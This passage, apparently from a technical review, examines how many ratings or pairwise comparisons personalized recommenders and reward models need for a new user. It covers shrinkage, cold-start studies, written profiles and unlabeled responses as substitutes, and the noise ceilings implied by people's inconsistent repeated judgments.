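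Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, the film usually gets 0.4 more than that, and the user usually gives 0.3 less. If the user's vector is (0.5, −0.2) and the film's is (0.8, 0.5), their dot product is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.0 stars.

The computer adjusts the numbers in the vectors to reduce the squared errors on known ratings. Nobody specifies in advance what the numbers mean. Sun, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation*, used vectors of 15 numbers. For the MovieLens data, that means fitting about 150,000 numbers to a million ratings, then using those numbers to predict ratings for the other 23 million combinations of user and film.

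By the time a new user arrives, hundreds or thousands of people have rated each popular film, so the model already has good estimates of the film's offset and vector. The new user adds only 16 unknowns (one offset and 15 tastes). Personalized reward models that use weighted sums also learn the shared parts from earlier users, which leaves only the weights to estimate for each new user.

### Keeping a new user near the average

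A newcomer's first five ratings might all be of favorite films, which would make the person look far more generous than they are. Regularization guards against this by adding a penalty of λb_u² to the squared errors. Suppose a user has made n ratings, and on average they are d stars higher than the films' usual ratings. Leaving the taste vectors aside, the best estimate of the user's offset is

b_u = n / (n + λ) × d

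This is called shrinkage, because the estimate is always closer to zero than the observed difference. The table uses λ = 10 and a user whose ratings are 0.6 stars above the usual ones:

| Ratings | Share of the observed offset | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 95% | 0.57 |

The best value of λ is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance of people's true offsets. A λ of 10 is best if, for example, one person's ratings scatter by 1 star while people's true offsets differ by only about 0.3 stars. One rating is then weak evidence about the person, so the model should give it little weight.

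The formula also explains why learning curves flatten. If λ is set correctly, the share of the original uncertainty about a user's offset that remains after n ratings is λ/(n + λ). With λ = 10, the first ten ratings remove half of that uncertainty, the next ten remove a sixth, and the 30 after that remove another sixth. A similar penalty on p_u keeps a newcomer's estimated tastes near zero at first, so the earliest predictions are close to each film's usual rating.

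### How many ratings it takes to beat a simple average

For years, MovieLens required new users to rate 15 films before they received personalized recommendations. In *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, Kluver and Konstan (2014) tested whether this was a sensible number. They gave three common algorithms 1 to 19 ratings from each person who had rated at least 20 films, then measured how well the algorithms predicted that person's other ratings.

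The algorithms were compared with two baselines. One predicts each film's average rating, and the other adjusts this average for how generously the user rates films. The adjustment moves all of a user's predictions by the same amount, so both baselines recommend the same films in the same order.

Matrix factorization needed four ratings from a new user to predict more accurately than the baselines. A method that looks for similar users needed nine, and one that looks for similar films, which is very common in practice, still hadn't beaten them after 19. Kluver and Konstan recommend using a baseline for anyone with fewer than four ratings, and they describe the baseline that adjusts for a user's generosity as surprisingly accurate.

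Recommendations improved sooner than predictions. After two ratings, people rated the films that matrix factorization recommended higher than those the baseline recommended. GroupLens reported in *Recommending for New Users Is Surprisingly Difficult* (2014) that the best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat the plain average on most measures. But matrix factorization made the least personalized recommendations of the three algorithms, so some of its early lead may come from a better estimate of what everybody likes, as in some experiments with reward models.

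These break-even numbers probably apply best to committed users. Everyone in the data had rated at least 20 films, so people who lost interest after five aren't included.

### Where more ratings stop helping

Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin, in *User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation* (2012), measured how recommendations improve between 5 and 40 ratings, using part of the Netflix data. They hid a film that a user had given five stars, mixed it with 1,000 random films the user hadn't rated, and checked whether the algorithm put it in the top five. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. To estimate where the success rate levels off, they fitted the curve

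a(1 − e^(−bn))

where n is the number of ratings, a is the plateau and b determines how fast the curve approaches it. The fitted curves give these success rates:

| Method | 5 ratings | 10 ratings | 20 ratings | Plateau | Ratings to reach 80% of the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (PureSVD) | 10.8% | 16.4% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 13 |
| Matrix factorization (AsySVD) | 7.2% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 13 |
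| Similar genre, actors and other content | 8.6% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 7 |

The content-based method levels off soonest, but at a much lower rate than PureSVD. It does better than AsySVD with five ratings but worse with 20. A method can therefore plateau early because it has run out of useful features, even if there is more to learn about the person.

The figures in the last column are probably somewhat too low. The fitted curve starts at zero, but an algorithm without personal data could often find a film the user likes by recommending popular ones. If that alone succeeded 8% of the time, PureSVD would need about 16 ratings to achieve 80% of the gain from personal data. Cremonesi and colleagues also appear to have compared people who had rated few films with others who had rated many, so some of the curve's rise may reflect differences between the two groups.

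Cremonesi and colleagues then recruited 900 people, who each rated 5, 10 or 20 films of their choice and judged how well five recommendations matched their taste. For both PureSVD and the content-based method, people found the recommendations most relevant after 10 ratings. Overall satisfaction was about the same whether they rated 5, 10 or 20 films. The researchers conclude that ten ratings are enough.

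Perceived relevance fell between 10 and 20 ratings, even though PureSVD's measured success rate was still rising. Cremonesi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort made people less appreciative. In a smaller test, 60 people all received the same five popular films, and those who had to rate ten films first were less satisfied than those who had rated five. But the drop in perceived relevance may also come partly from differences between the teams of students who recruited and interviewed participants, because each number of ratings had different teams. The experiment is good evidence that people don't notice much benefit from a second ten ratings, but weaker evidence that those ratings do harm.

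### Sign-up interviews

Choosing which films to ask about is harder than choosing which responses to compare, because many people haven't seen a given film. In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues first considered asking about the films with the most varied ratings. In a pilot test, two people each had to look through several hundred titles before finding ten they could rate. Varied ratings can also be misleading, since a film rated only twice, one star and five stars, would rank high but be almost useless for finding similar users.

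One study tested strategies for choosing which films to show new users, using 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed each person ten titles per page until they had rated at least ten films. People who saw the most popular films first needed 1.9 pages on average, and people who saw films related to those they had already rated needed 2.3. The site's existing method, which showed mostly random films, required 7.0. This part of the study measured users' effort, not the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

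To measure accuracy, Rashid and colleagues simulated sign-ups using 7,335 people who had each rated at least 200 films. Showing related films produced the most ratings, but predictions based on 57 of these ratings were only about as accurate as predictions based on eight ratings of random films. They suggest that the related films were too alike. Someone who has rated one *Star Trek* film highly will probably like the others too, so asking about each one adds little.

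In 2011, Golbandi, Koren and Lempel proposed tailored interviews for new users in *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees*. In an example from their 2013 patent, *Bootstrapping recommender system and method*, the interview begins with *The Royal Tenenbaums*, and the new user answers "like", "dislike" or "unknown". Users who like it are then asked about *Armageddon*, and those who give another answer get a different question.

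Each answer narrows the earlier users down to those who answered the same way. To build the tree, the computer tries every film as the next question and keeps the one whose answers would best predict the earlier users' other ratings. The newcomer's predicted rating for any film is that film's average rating in their final group.

Small groups give unreliable averages, so Koren and colleagues shrink each group's average towards that of the larger group it came from. They give the larger group's average the weight of about 200 ratings (the parameter λ). If 50 people in a group have rated a film, their own average therefore counts for about 20% of the estimate.

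Sun and colleagues found that trees with one question at a time stop improving after six or seven questions. By then, the groups of earlier users are too small to divide further. Seven questions with three possible answers each could produce 2,187 groups, while the MovieLens experiment had only about 4,500 people to build the tree from. The plateau therefore depends on the number of earlier users as well as on how many questions the newcomer has answered.

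The seven questions also provide very little information. More than 80% of people typically answer "unknown" to each one, so the average person gives an opinion on only one or two films. Sun and colleagues instead asked up to four questions per screen and used all the answers together to predict ratings, which let accuracy keep improving up to about 20 questions.

The total improvement was still small. On the Netflix data, the typical error (the root mean square error) fell by less than 0.02 stars from about 0.93, or about 2%. Much of the remaining error arises because people rate the same film inconsistently. Recommender researchers call the resulting limit on accuracy the "magic barrier", as Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues explain in *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025). Even a small drop in average error can change which films rank highest,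 so recommendations could still be noticeably better.

### Choice tasks in market research

When they can, market researchers usually ask people to choose between products instead of rating them. In a choice-based conjoint study, each task shows several versions of a product that differ in features such as brand, packaging and price, and the respondent picks one or "none". The researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to a product's appeal. With two versions and no "none" option, their usual statistical model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

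In *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, Johnson and Orme (1996) reanalyzed 21 commercial surveys with about 100,000 choices in total. Each respondent had completed 8 to 20 tasks. To measure reliability, Johnson and Orme repeatedly split a survey's respondents into two random halves and checked how closely the estimates from the two halves matched.

Estimates from later tasks in the survey were slightly more reliable than estimates from earlier ones, even though respondents sped up from about 35 seconds on the first task to 12 on the last. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports similar results for online participants, with only a limited decline in the quality of answers over as many as 30 tasks.

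Doubling the number of tasks per person reduced the disagreement between the two halves by about 30%. Johnson and Orme conclude that this is as good as doubling the number of respondents, but their calculation seems too favorable to extra tasks. They assume that doubling the respondents would also reduce disagreement by about 30%, which is how much a standard error would fall. But their measure of disagreement is one minus a squared correlation, which behaves more like a variance and should fall by about half. On that basis, doubling the tasks is worth roughly 50% more respondents. We would expect this if tastes vary, since more answers from the same people don't make the sample more representative.

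These results concern the average tastes of a group. Johnson and Orme note that such surveys seldom provided enough data to estimate one respondent's tastes, and most of the surveys had no separate choices on which to test predictions. The study therefore can't show how many choices a personalized model needs, but it does show that people can answer 20 questions in a row without becoming less reliable, at least when each question takes only seconds.

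It also shows that people's answers can change during a survey. In the first task, brand was 1.9 times as important as price, but by the tenth task the two were about equal. Johnson and Orme suggest that respondents rely on brand at first and learn to weigh the other features with experience. The shift was much smaller among respondents who had already done a similar exercise.

A chatbot user who makes 20 comparisons in one sitting might change in the same way, for example by noticing factual errors more and formatting less. The model would then learn the preferences the user has after practice, which may not match how they react to a single answer in ordinary use.

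Johnson and Orme also tested collecting more data by asking people for their second-best option. The second choice took only 14% as much time as the first. But second choices consistently understated the appeal of each feature's most popular version, so Johnson and Orme advise against using them. Researchers who turn four PRISM ratings into six pairs may have a similar problem, because three of the six pairs don't include the person's favorite.

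### Sixty days of payments

Companies with long customer records can measure what happens after hundreds of observations per person. Dou, Zhang and colleagues used payment histories from Alipay, a Chinese payment app, in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (August 2026). They trained a network to summarize each person's past payments as a list of numbers that matches a description of their later behavior. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use these summaries in 50 business tasks, including marketing, risk control and preference prediction.

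Extending the history from 30 to 60 days clearly improved the results, but extending it from 60 to 120 days helped only a little. The typical user has about six recorded events a day, so 60 days is about 360 events. Dou and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to repetition, since another month of the same bills and commutes adds little new information.

The plateau also depends on how the network receives the data. When Dou and colleagues compressed the histories into short codes before giving them to the network, longer records became more useful. The compressed version overtook the original at about 64 days of history, and its lead grew with longer histories. At least part of the plateau therefore occurred because the network had difficulty using long, repetitive records, even though they contained further information.

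We can't convert 60 days into a number of comparisons, because a payment isn't a choice between two options that someone has carefully read, and the results are averages over many tasks, most of which have little to do with taste. Dou and colleagues also lengthened everyone's history at once, in both training and testing, so their curve doesn't show how quickly the system learns about one new person. The same pattern could still appear with chatbot users, because a hundred comparisons between answers to similar questions may contain little more information than twenty.

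### What carries over to AI responses

Reward models already have an equivalent of shrinkage, in which a new user's weights are pulled towards the average person's. The advice to rely on a baseline at first also applies to reward models, at least for the simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' work.

The film results probably make learning look faster than it would be with comparisons, partly because ratings contain generosity. If we subtract the predicted score of response B from that of response A, the average μ and the user's offset b_u cancel:

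(b_A − b_B) + p_u · (q_A − q_B)

Much of the early gain in predicting ratings comes from learning how generously a person rates, because that single offset is much easier to estimate than 15 tastes. Knowing it doesn't help to predict comparisons, since someone who gives two responses five and four stars makes the same choice as someone who gives them three and two. The film results for recommendations are therefore more relevant, because generosity doesn't affect them.

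A rating also contains more information than a comparison. Ten ratings on a five-star scale provide at most 23 bits, and ten comparisons provide at most ten. Even if we could ignore differences in how generously people rate, the ten ratings found to be enough might correspond to 20 or more comparisons.

The largest difference between recommending films and predicting preferences for chatbot responses is that thousands of people rate the same film, while usually only one person judges a particular response. Matrix factorization learns a film's vector from its ratings, so it can't learn one for a new response, which has no ratings yet. A preference model therefore has to handle new items as well as new users, and it has to infer each response's qualities from its text.

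Results for new films suggest that this is a serious disadvantage. Using Netflix Prize data, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) found that even ten ratings of a new film predicted further ratings better than metadata such as its genre and cast. Those ratings apparently reflect qualities of the film that the metadata leaves out.

A reward model has more to go on than a film site with only metadata, such as a cast list, which doesn't show whether a film is funny. The model's input is the full text of the response, which contains everything the user will react to. But the 4,096 numbers that represent the text may not capture the qualities people disagree about. If they don't, a personalized model could behave like the content-based method in the Netflix experiment, which levelled off after few ratings and well below the best method. The nearly flat curves for Reddit TLDR workers between 50 and 150 comparisons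 would fit this explanation, but they would also fit workers who agree with each other.

A fixed questionnaire would recover some of the advantage of shared items, because chatbot developers could use people's choices to learn a vector for each response in it, as a film site does for each film. *Choice Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2014) describes a similar recommender system, in which new users choose between items whose vectors come from earlier users' ratings. The chatbot developers' model would still need the text of new responses to predict choices between them.

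Chatbot users don't have to skip unfamiliar items, since they can read both responses, but reading takes much longer than recognizing a film title. In a test with 76 people, Sun and colleagues found that answering a screen of four films took about 10 seconds with "like", "dislike" or "unknown", and 14 seconds with star ratings. Two 250-word responses take about two minutes to read. Ten comparisons would take about 20 minutes, so a questionnaire that seems short for a film site could be far too long for a chatbot.

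## What can stand in for comparisons: descriptions, past text and unlabeled responses

If ten comparisons take a chatbot user 20 minutes, developers have good reason to look for information that takes the user less time to provide. People can describe their tastes in a few sentences, and many have already written reviews or posts. Developers can also generate any number of responses that nobody has judged. We can measure the value of each source by how many comparisons would help the model as much.

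### What a written description is worth

Take the earlier example of two equally common types of user, who like short or long answers, follow their taste 80% of the time and differ on a quarter of pairs. A new user writes "I like short answers". If 80% of people describe this taste correctly, the sentence is exactly as informative as one choice between a short and a long answer. It is worth more if people know themselves better:

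| People who describe the taste correctly | Equivalent comparisons between a short and a long answer | Equivalent random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 94% | 3 | 12 |
| 98% | 5 | 19 |

A sentence takes seconds to write, so describing a preference saves the user time even at the lowest of these rates. A description that covers several unrelated tastes saves comparisons on each of them.

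The most favorable case is the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, in which writing a user's tastes into Gemini's prompt did about as well as the ten-model router. The description replaced all of the user's comparisons, but it corresponds to what a person with perfect self-knowledge would write.

There is less evidence on descriptions by real people. In Peng and colleagues' study of app screens, participants' own descriptions apparently helped, but the preference model's picks did much better, so other information could still add a lot.

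In recommender systems, a language model given only a written description can compete with ratings-based collaborative filtering when a user has little or no history, according to *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences* (2023).

People may leave out something important because it doesn't occur to them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a reader who likes articles about tennis. They might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a few liked articles may not show which. The researchers had a language model interview people with open-ended questions, then tested how well it predicted their decisions. The interviews worked better than existing methods for recommending content and checking email addresses, and about as well for moral questions. Participants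 also found the interviews less work than writing a prompt or labeling examples.

### What people have already written

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three records of a person's tastes: the usual table of which users had interacted with which items, a free-form text profile, and a short list of features that a language model extracted from the text. When users had few interactions, predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as histories grew.

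The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive value. A developer building a personalized reward model that uses weighted sums might therefore be able to turn a profile into a few numbers and use them as a new user's starting weights. Combining all three records gave the best predictions, so the interactions still added information beyond the text.

Estimates of how much preference data can be replaced with text are easy to misread, because they may refer to everyone's data or to one person's. In *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling*, Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers (2022) summarize their result as "1 GPT2 = 100 users", meaning that GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, can replace about 100 people's worth of data for training a film recommender, not 100 ratings from the newcomer. They also note that GPT-2's training text may have included some of the MovieLens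 data, which would make their estimate too high.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, used past text without any comparisons. For each request, a language model writes 64 candidate responses. A small network then scores each candidate using lists of numbers that the language model has already computed for the request, the user's profile and the candidate. The profile consists of three or six relevant items from the user's history or, in some datasets, a written summary.

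The network learns to predict how closely each candidate matches the text that the user wrote. The match is measured by ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap score that Zhang and He used. The network has no weights specific to any one user. It learns from many people how a profile relates to a person's writing, so a new user needs only a profile.

On three datasets of texts explaining why a product or place suits a user, this method matched personalized reward models that learn from each user's labeled comparisons. It used a summary of the user's history instead of comparisons, and the median user had eight recorded interactions.

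However, success here means overlap with the user's own writing, not agreement with the user's choices. Someone who writes long, rambling reviews may prefer to read short ones. The small network also had an advantage because it was trained on the same measure used to test it. When the researchers switched to BLEU, its selections still scored higher than those of four general reward models on all nine datasets. But BLEU also measures shared words, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the selected texts.

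A longer history helped on some tasks but not on others:

| Recorded items per user | Paraphrased tweets | Scholarly titles | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.410 | – | 0.150 |
| 10–24 | 0.409 | – | 0.183 |
| 25–49 | 0.420 | 0.369 | 0.195 |
| 50–99 | 0.446 | 0.390 | 0.195 |
| 100 or more | 0.478 (fewer than ten users) | 0.410 | 0.139 |

The numbers are ROUGE-L scores for the selected candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. On these tasks the profile always contained only three items, so a longer history could help only by offering more relevant items to choose from. The groups also contain different people, and those who write more may be easier to imitate. For longer answers to questions, the researchers found no consistent trend.

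Combining raw text with a description drawn from it can also improve results. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, a language model infers a person's preferences from their writing. Adding the inferred preferences to examples in the prompt improved results by up to 9% over the examples alone.

### Profiles need a model that can use them

Adding a profile can also make predictions worse. For Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues built each user's profile from the ten past posts most relevant to the current question. They report that adding this raw text to a standard reward model's input lowers its accuracy. Such models are trained on prompts and responses without any personal history, so they are not trained to separate background about the user from the request. Ma and colleagues therefore left profiles out of their main tests of standard reward models.

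The general reward models in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* did receive the profile, but even the best of them achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement in ROUGE-L from choosing among the 64 candidates, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

Models designed for personalization had mixed results on Personalized RewardBench. All the models in this table have 8 billion parameters:

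| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Population model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

GPO and VPL beat the population model by 6 to 10 points on two subjects and did slightly worse on the third. But the population model was a weak baseline, since the general reward model was much more accurate on all three subjects without any personal data. GPO and VPL were no more accurate on average than the general reward model.

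Information about the current question can be much more useful than a general profile. Human raters were given a list of what each asker wanted and scored how well the responses met those wishes. Preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and rejected responses 1.4 to 1.5, so anyone with the list could identify the preferred response in most pairs. The gap is largely by design, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the responses to follow or ignore the list. Still, a user who adds "keep it under 100 words" to a request tells the model something it might otherwise need many comparisons to infer.

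### Learning from responses nobody has judged

Unlabeled responses show what kinds of responses the model will have to score, though they contain no information about a particular user. PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, labels some of these responses with its own predictions and adds them to the training data.

The first step makes scores comparable across prompts. Suppose the model gives the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and those to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Both predictions are correct. But the rejected response to the first prompt scores far higher than the chosen response to the second, so no single cutoff can separate responses the user likes from ones they don't. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty to the usual one for each comparison:

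0.01 × ((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. If it succeeded completely, the responses in both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5. An unlabeled response has no paired response to average with, so PerSPL relies on the model's scores staying centered on new prompts too.

Next, PerSPL converts scores into probabilities for each user. Suppose a user has made five comparisons, in which the chosen responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 and the rejected ones score −0.8, −0.7, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. PerSPL sorts the ten scores and assigns 100% to chosen responses and 0% to rejected ones. Wherever a higher score has a lower percentage than the score just below it, PerSPL averages the two percentages. Here the chosen response at −0.1 and the rejected one at 0.1 are out of order, so both get 50%. Scores of −0.2 or less get 0%, and scores of 0.2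 or more get 100%.

In the third step, the model scores a large sample of unlabeled responses for each user. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena. At that threshold, the model labels a response as liked if its probability of being liked is above 80%, labels it as disliked if that probability is below 20%, and skips it otherwise. In the example, the model labels a response that scores 0.5 as liked and one that scores −0.5 as disliked, and it skips one that scores 0. The same response can get different labels for different users.

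This confidence is easy to overrate, because five comparisons can't justify a probability of 0% or 100%, and the model has already adjusted its scores to fit those same comparisons. The threshold mainly removes responses with middling scores.

Finally, PerSPL starts again from random values and trains on the real comparisons and its own labels together. The real comparisons keep 60% to 80% of the weight. It then uses the new model to replace the labels and repeats the process. For new users, only the personal weights change.

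Xu and colleagues tested the centering and the unlabeled responses separately and together. The HelpSteer2 results are for the more varied simulated users, and those for Reddit TLDR are for real workers, with 100 comparisons from each seen worker:

| Training | HelpSteer2, seen | HelpSteer2, new | Reddit TLDR, seen | Reddit TLDR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.4% | 64.5% | 69.5% | 69.7% |
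| With centering | 65.5% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| With unlabeled responses | 62.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| With both | 66.0% | 65.0% | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Centering alone makes almost no difference, as expected, because accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Adding unlabeled responses without centering lowers accuracy for seen users by 3 to 6 points. When scores aren't comparable across prompts, many labels reflect the prompt rather than the user's taste.

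With centering, the unlabeled responses help slightly. For new users, they add 0.5 points on HelpSteer2 and 0.4 on Reddit TLDR compared with training on comparisons alone. These gains are about the same size as the variation between runs.

On HelpSteer2, increasing the support set from 10 to 50 comparisons probably raised accuracy for new users by about one point. A pool of 50,000 unlabeled responses raised it by half a point. If the first additional comparisons help most, the pool could replace at most about 20 additional comparisons from each new user.

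Unlabeled responses seem to substitute for comparisons better for the seen Reddit TLDR workers. Using 150 comparisons from each worker instead of 100 didn't improve the model trained only on comparisons (69.0% against 69.5%), while adding about 150,000 unlabeled summaries to the 100 comparisons per worker improved accuracy by 1.2 points. Generating or collecting these responses takes no work from the users, although the developer has to pay for the computation.

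The source of the unlabeled responses also matters. In a test on PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated users' choices to make the task harder. Unlabeled responses from the same language models as the labeled ones raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%, while responses from two other models raised it only to 82.2%. A developer who switches to a new chatbot model may therefore get less from old unlabeled responses.

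### How substitutes go wrong

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* points out that people don't fully understand their own preferences and have trouble putting them into words. If only 65% of people describe a taste correctly, a description in the example with two types provides less than half as much evidence as one choice between a short and a long answer.

A model that gives too much weight to a user's description can perform worse than one without it. If the model assumes that descriptions are 95% reliable, it starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favor of what the user wrote. When a user's description is wrong, choices that match their true taste must outnumber the others by three before the model favors that taste. That takes about 20 random comparisons on average, compared with about seven for a model that correctly assumes 65% reliability.

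Stereotypes cause the same problem. If 65% of engineers like technical detail and the model assumes nearly all of them do, it will be wrong about most of the other 35% until they have made enough choices to correct it, and they may give up before then. A profile can also be so general that it fits nearly everyone, like many of the personas that Ryan and colleagues generated.

The labels in PerSPL can reinforce mistakes in a similar way. If a new user's first few comparisons happen to favor long answers, the model labels long unlabeled responses as liked and short ones as disliked. The next round of training then treats those labels, possibly hundreds of them, as further evidence, even though they all derive from the same few comparisons. The threshold and the weight on real comparisons limit this effect, but adding unlabeled responses cannot reveal that the model has misjudged this user.

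A developer could use a person's description or profile to make the first predictions, then check it by asking for a few comparisons on the tastes it mentions. If the person's choices agree with the description, the developer can stop asking early. If they don't, the model should give the description less weight.

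## Why accuracy stops rising

If a developer keeps collecting comparisons from the same person, accuracy eventually stops improving. One possible reason is that the person's answers vary, in which case no model could do better. Accuracy can also plateau because the model can't represent the person's tastes, because those tastes depend on the situation or change over time, or because the comparisons don't cover what the person asks about later. A developer can address most of these causes, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

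### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Suppose a person would pick response A with probability p each time they saw a particular comparison. A model can do no better than predict the more likely answer, so its accuracy on this comparison is at most

max(p, 1 − p)

The average of this over all comparisons is the noise ceiling. We can't observe p, but we can ask the same question twice. The two answers match with probability

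p² + (1 − p)²

The repeat agreement, a, is the probability that a person gives the same answer when shown the same comparison twice, averaged over all comparisons. If someone picks their favorite 90% of the time on every comparison, their repeat agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, and their noise ceiling is 90%. Repeat agreement is lower than the ceiling because a slip in just one of the two answers makes them differ.

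Another person could have the same repeat agreement but a lower noise ceiling. Suppose they always give the same answer on 64% of comparisons and flip a coin on the other 36%. Half of the coin flips match, so their repeat agreement is also 82%. A model can only guess the coin flips and will be right about half the time, so their noise ceiling is 82%.

No other pattern of answers gives a ceiling outside this range. To see why, let s = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain answer. The best accuracy on a comparison is then (1 + s)/2, and the chance of matching answers is (1 + s²)/2. Since s² is never larger than s, the ceiling is at least a. The average of s also can't exceed the square root of the average of s², which is √(2a − 1). Therefore

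a ≤ noise ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Repeat agreement | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 68% | 68–80% |
| 75% | 75–85% |
| 82% | 82–90% |
| 90% | 90–95% |

Asking a third time doesn't narrow the range. Two answers match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three all match with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so both match rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p). It takes at least four answers to the same question to start distinguishing a person who is slightly unreliable on everything from one who is certain about some comparisons and guesses on the rest.

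The formula assumes that the two answers are independent and that p doesn't change between them. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the repeat agreement will be too high. A longer gap makes remembering less likely but gives tastes more time to change, which lowers the agreement.

### Rating the same film twice

Hill and colleagues showed in 1995 that people rate the same film differently at different times. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) measured a root-mean-square difference of 0.557 to 0.816 points between repeated ratings, and found that the order of the films and the time of rating affected the noise. Both ratings contain noise, so a perfect prediction would be closer to either rating than the two are to each other. If both are equally noisy, its root-mean-square error would be the measured difference divided by √2, or about 0.39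 to 0.58 points.

This smallest possible error is called the magic barrier. Said, Jain and colleagues described it mathematically in *Users and Noise* (2012). For *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012), they asked users of a commercial film site for new opinions on films they had already rated, and 306 users gave 6,299 second opinions.

A person's ordinary ratings partly indicate how consistently they rate. On the same site, people whose ratings varied less within a genre also tended to repeat their ratings more closely, with a correlation of about 0.4. Algorithms also predicted these people's ratings more accurately. Part of that advantage may be unrelated to noise, because ratings that vary less are easier to predict even if the person never changes their mind.

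Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people rate five trailers five times each. The ratings stayed constant in only about 35% of cases. The ranking of three recommenders changed from one round of ratings to the next, and even the best possible recommender didn't always come first. More ratings make such rankings more reliable, but the closer two systems are to the barrier, the harder it is to tell which is better.

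Jasberg and Sizov also applied the noise they had measured to the Netflix Prize and estimated a barrier of 0.67 stars. The winning entry had an error of 0.86, so noise would account for about 60% of its squared error. This estimate assumes that people are as inconsistent about films as about trailers. It may also be too high, because they calculated the barrier for their own experiment, 0.73, from only the cases in which ratings changed. Including the cases in which ratings stayed the same would lower that barrier to about 0.58.

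We can't convert these figures into a noise ceiling for comparisons, because some of the noise is variation in how generously people rate, which doesn't affect comparisons.

### Comparing the same AI responses twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested how consistently people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared two chatbot responses to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which implies a noise ceiling of 68–80% on a model's accuracy. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

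With only 75 repeats, the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 points. It may also be too low for our purposes, because participants could answer "about the same", and the researchers seem to have counted that as a change. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the whole study. If the same share of repeats were ties, and half of those would have matched in a forced choice, agreement would be 77% and the ceiling 77–87%.

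The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices on the "much better" pairs, although it had no earlier comparisons from the people in the test. The ceiling for such pairs is 74–85%, based on how often people made the same choice when they saw a pair again. The model could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling.

Another estimate comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank four conversations in the same trial. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one 69% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order. If we treat the two as repeated answers, the noise ceiling is 79–88%. But participants gave both within minutes of each other, so they aren't fully independent, and the difference in format could also cause some of the mismatches.

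Even so, noise can't explain how badly GPT-4o predicted these participants' preferences. When given the same four conversations and made to role-play each participant from their survey profile, it ordered only 61% of pairs as the participant did.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, describes one participant who tried to reproduce their own choices weeks later. The participant matched 60%, slightly less than the 64% they averaged when predicting other people's choices. This result comes from only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that remembering old answers doesn't always inflate people's agreement with their earlier choices.

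Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who gave an identical reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. They found 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

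The paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. The 136 pairs in that 20% would have to differ by about 59 points on average, even if the other 547 all differed by nearly 15. Yet the 44 of the 136 that were exact repeats differed by only 35 points.

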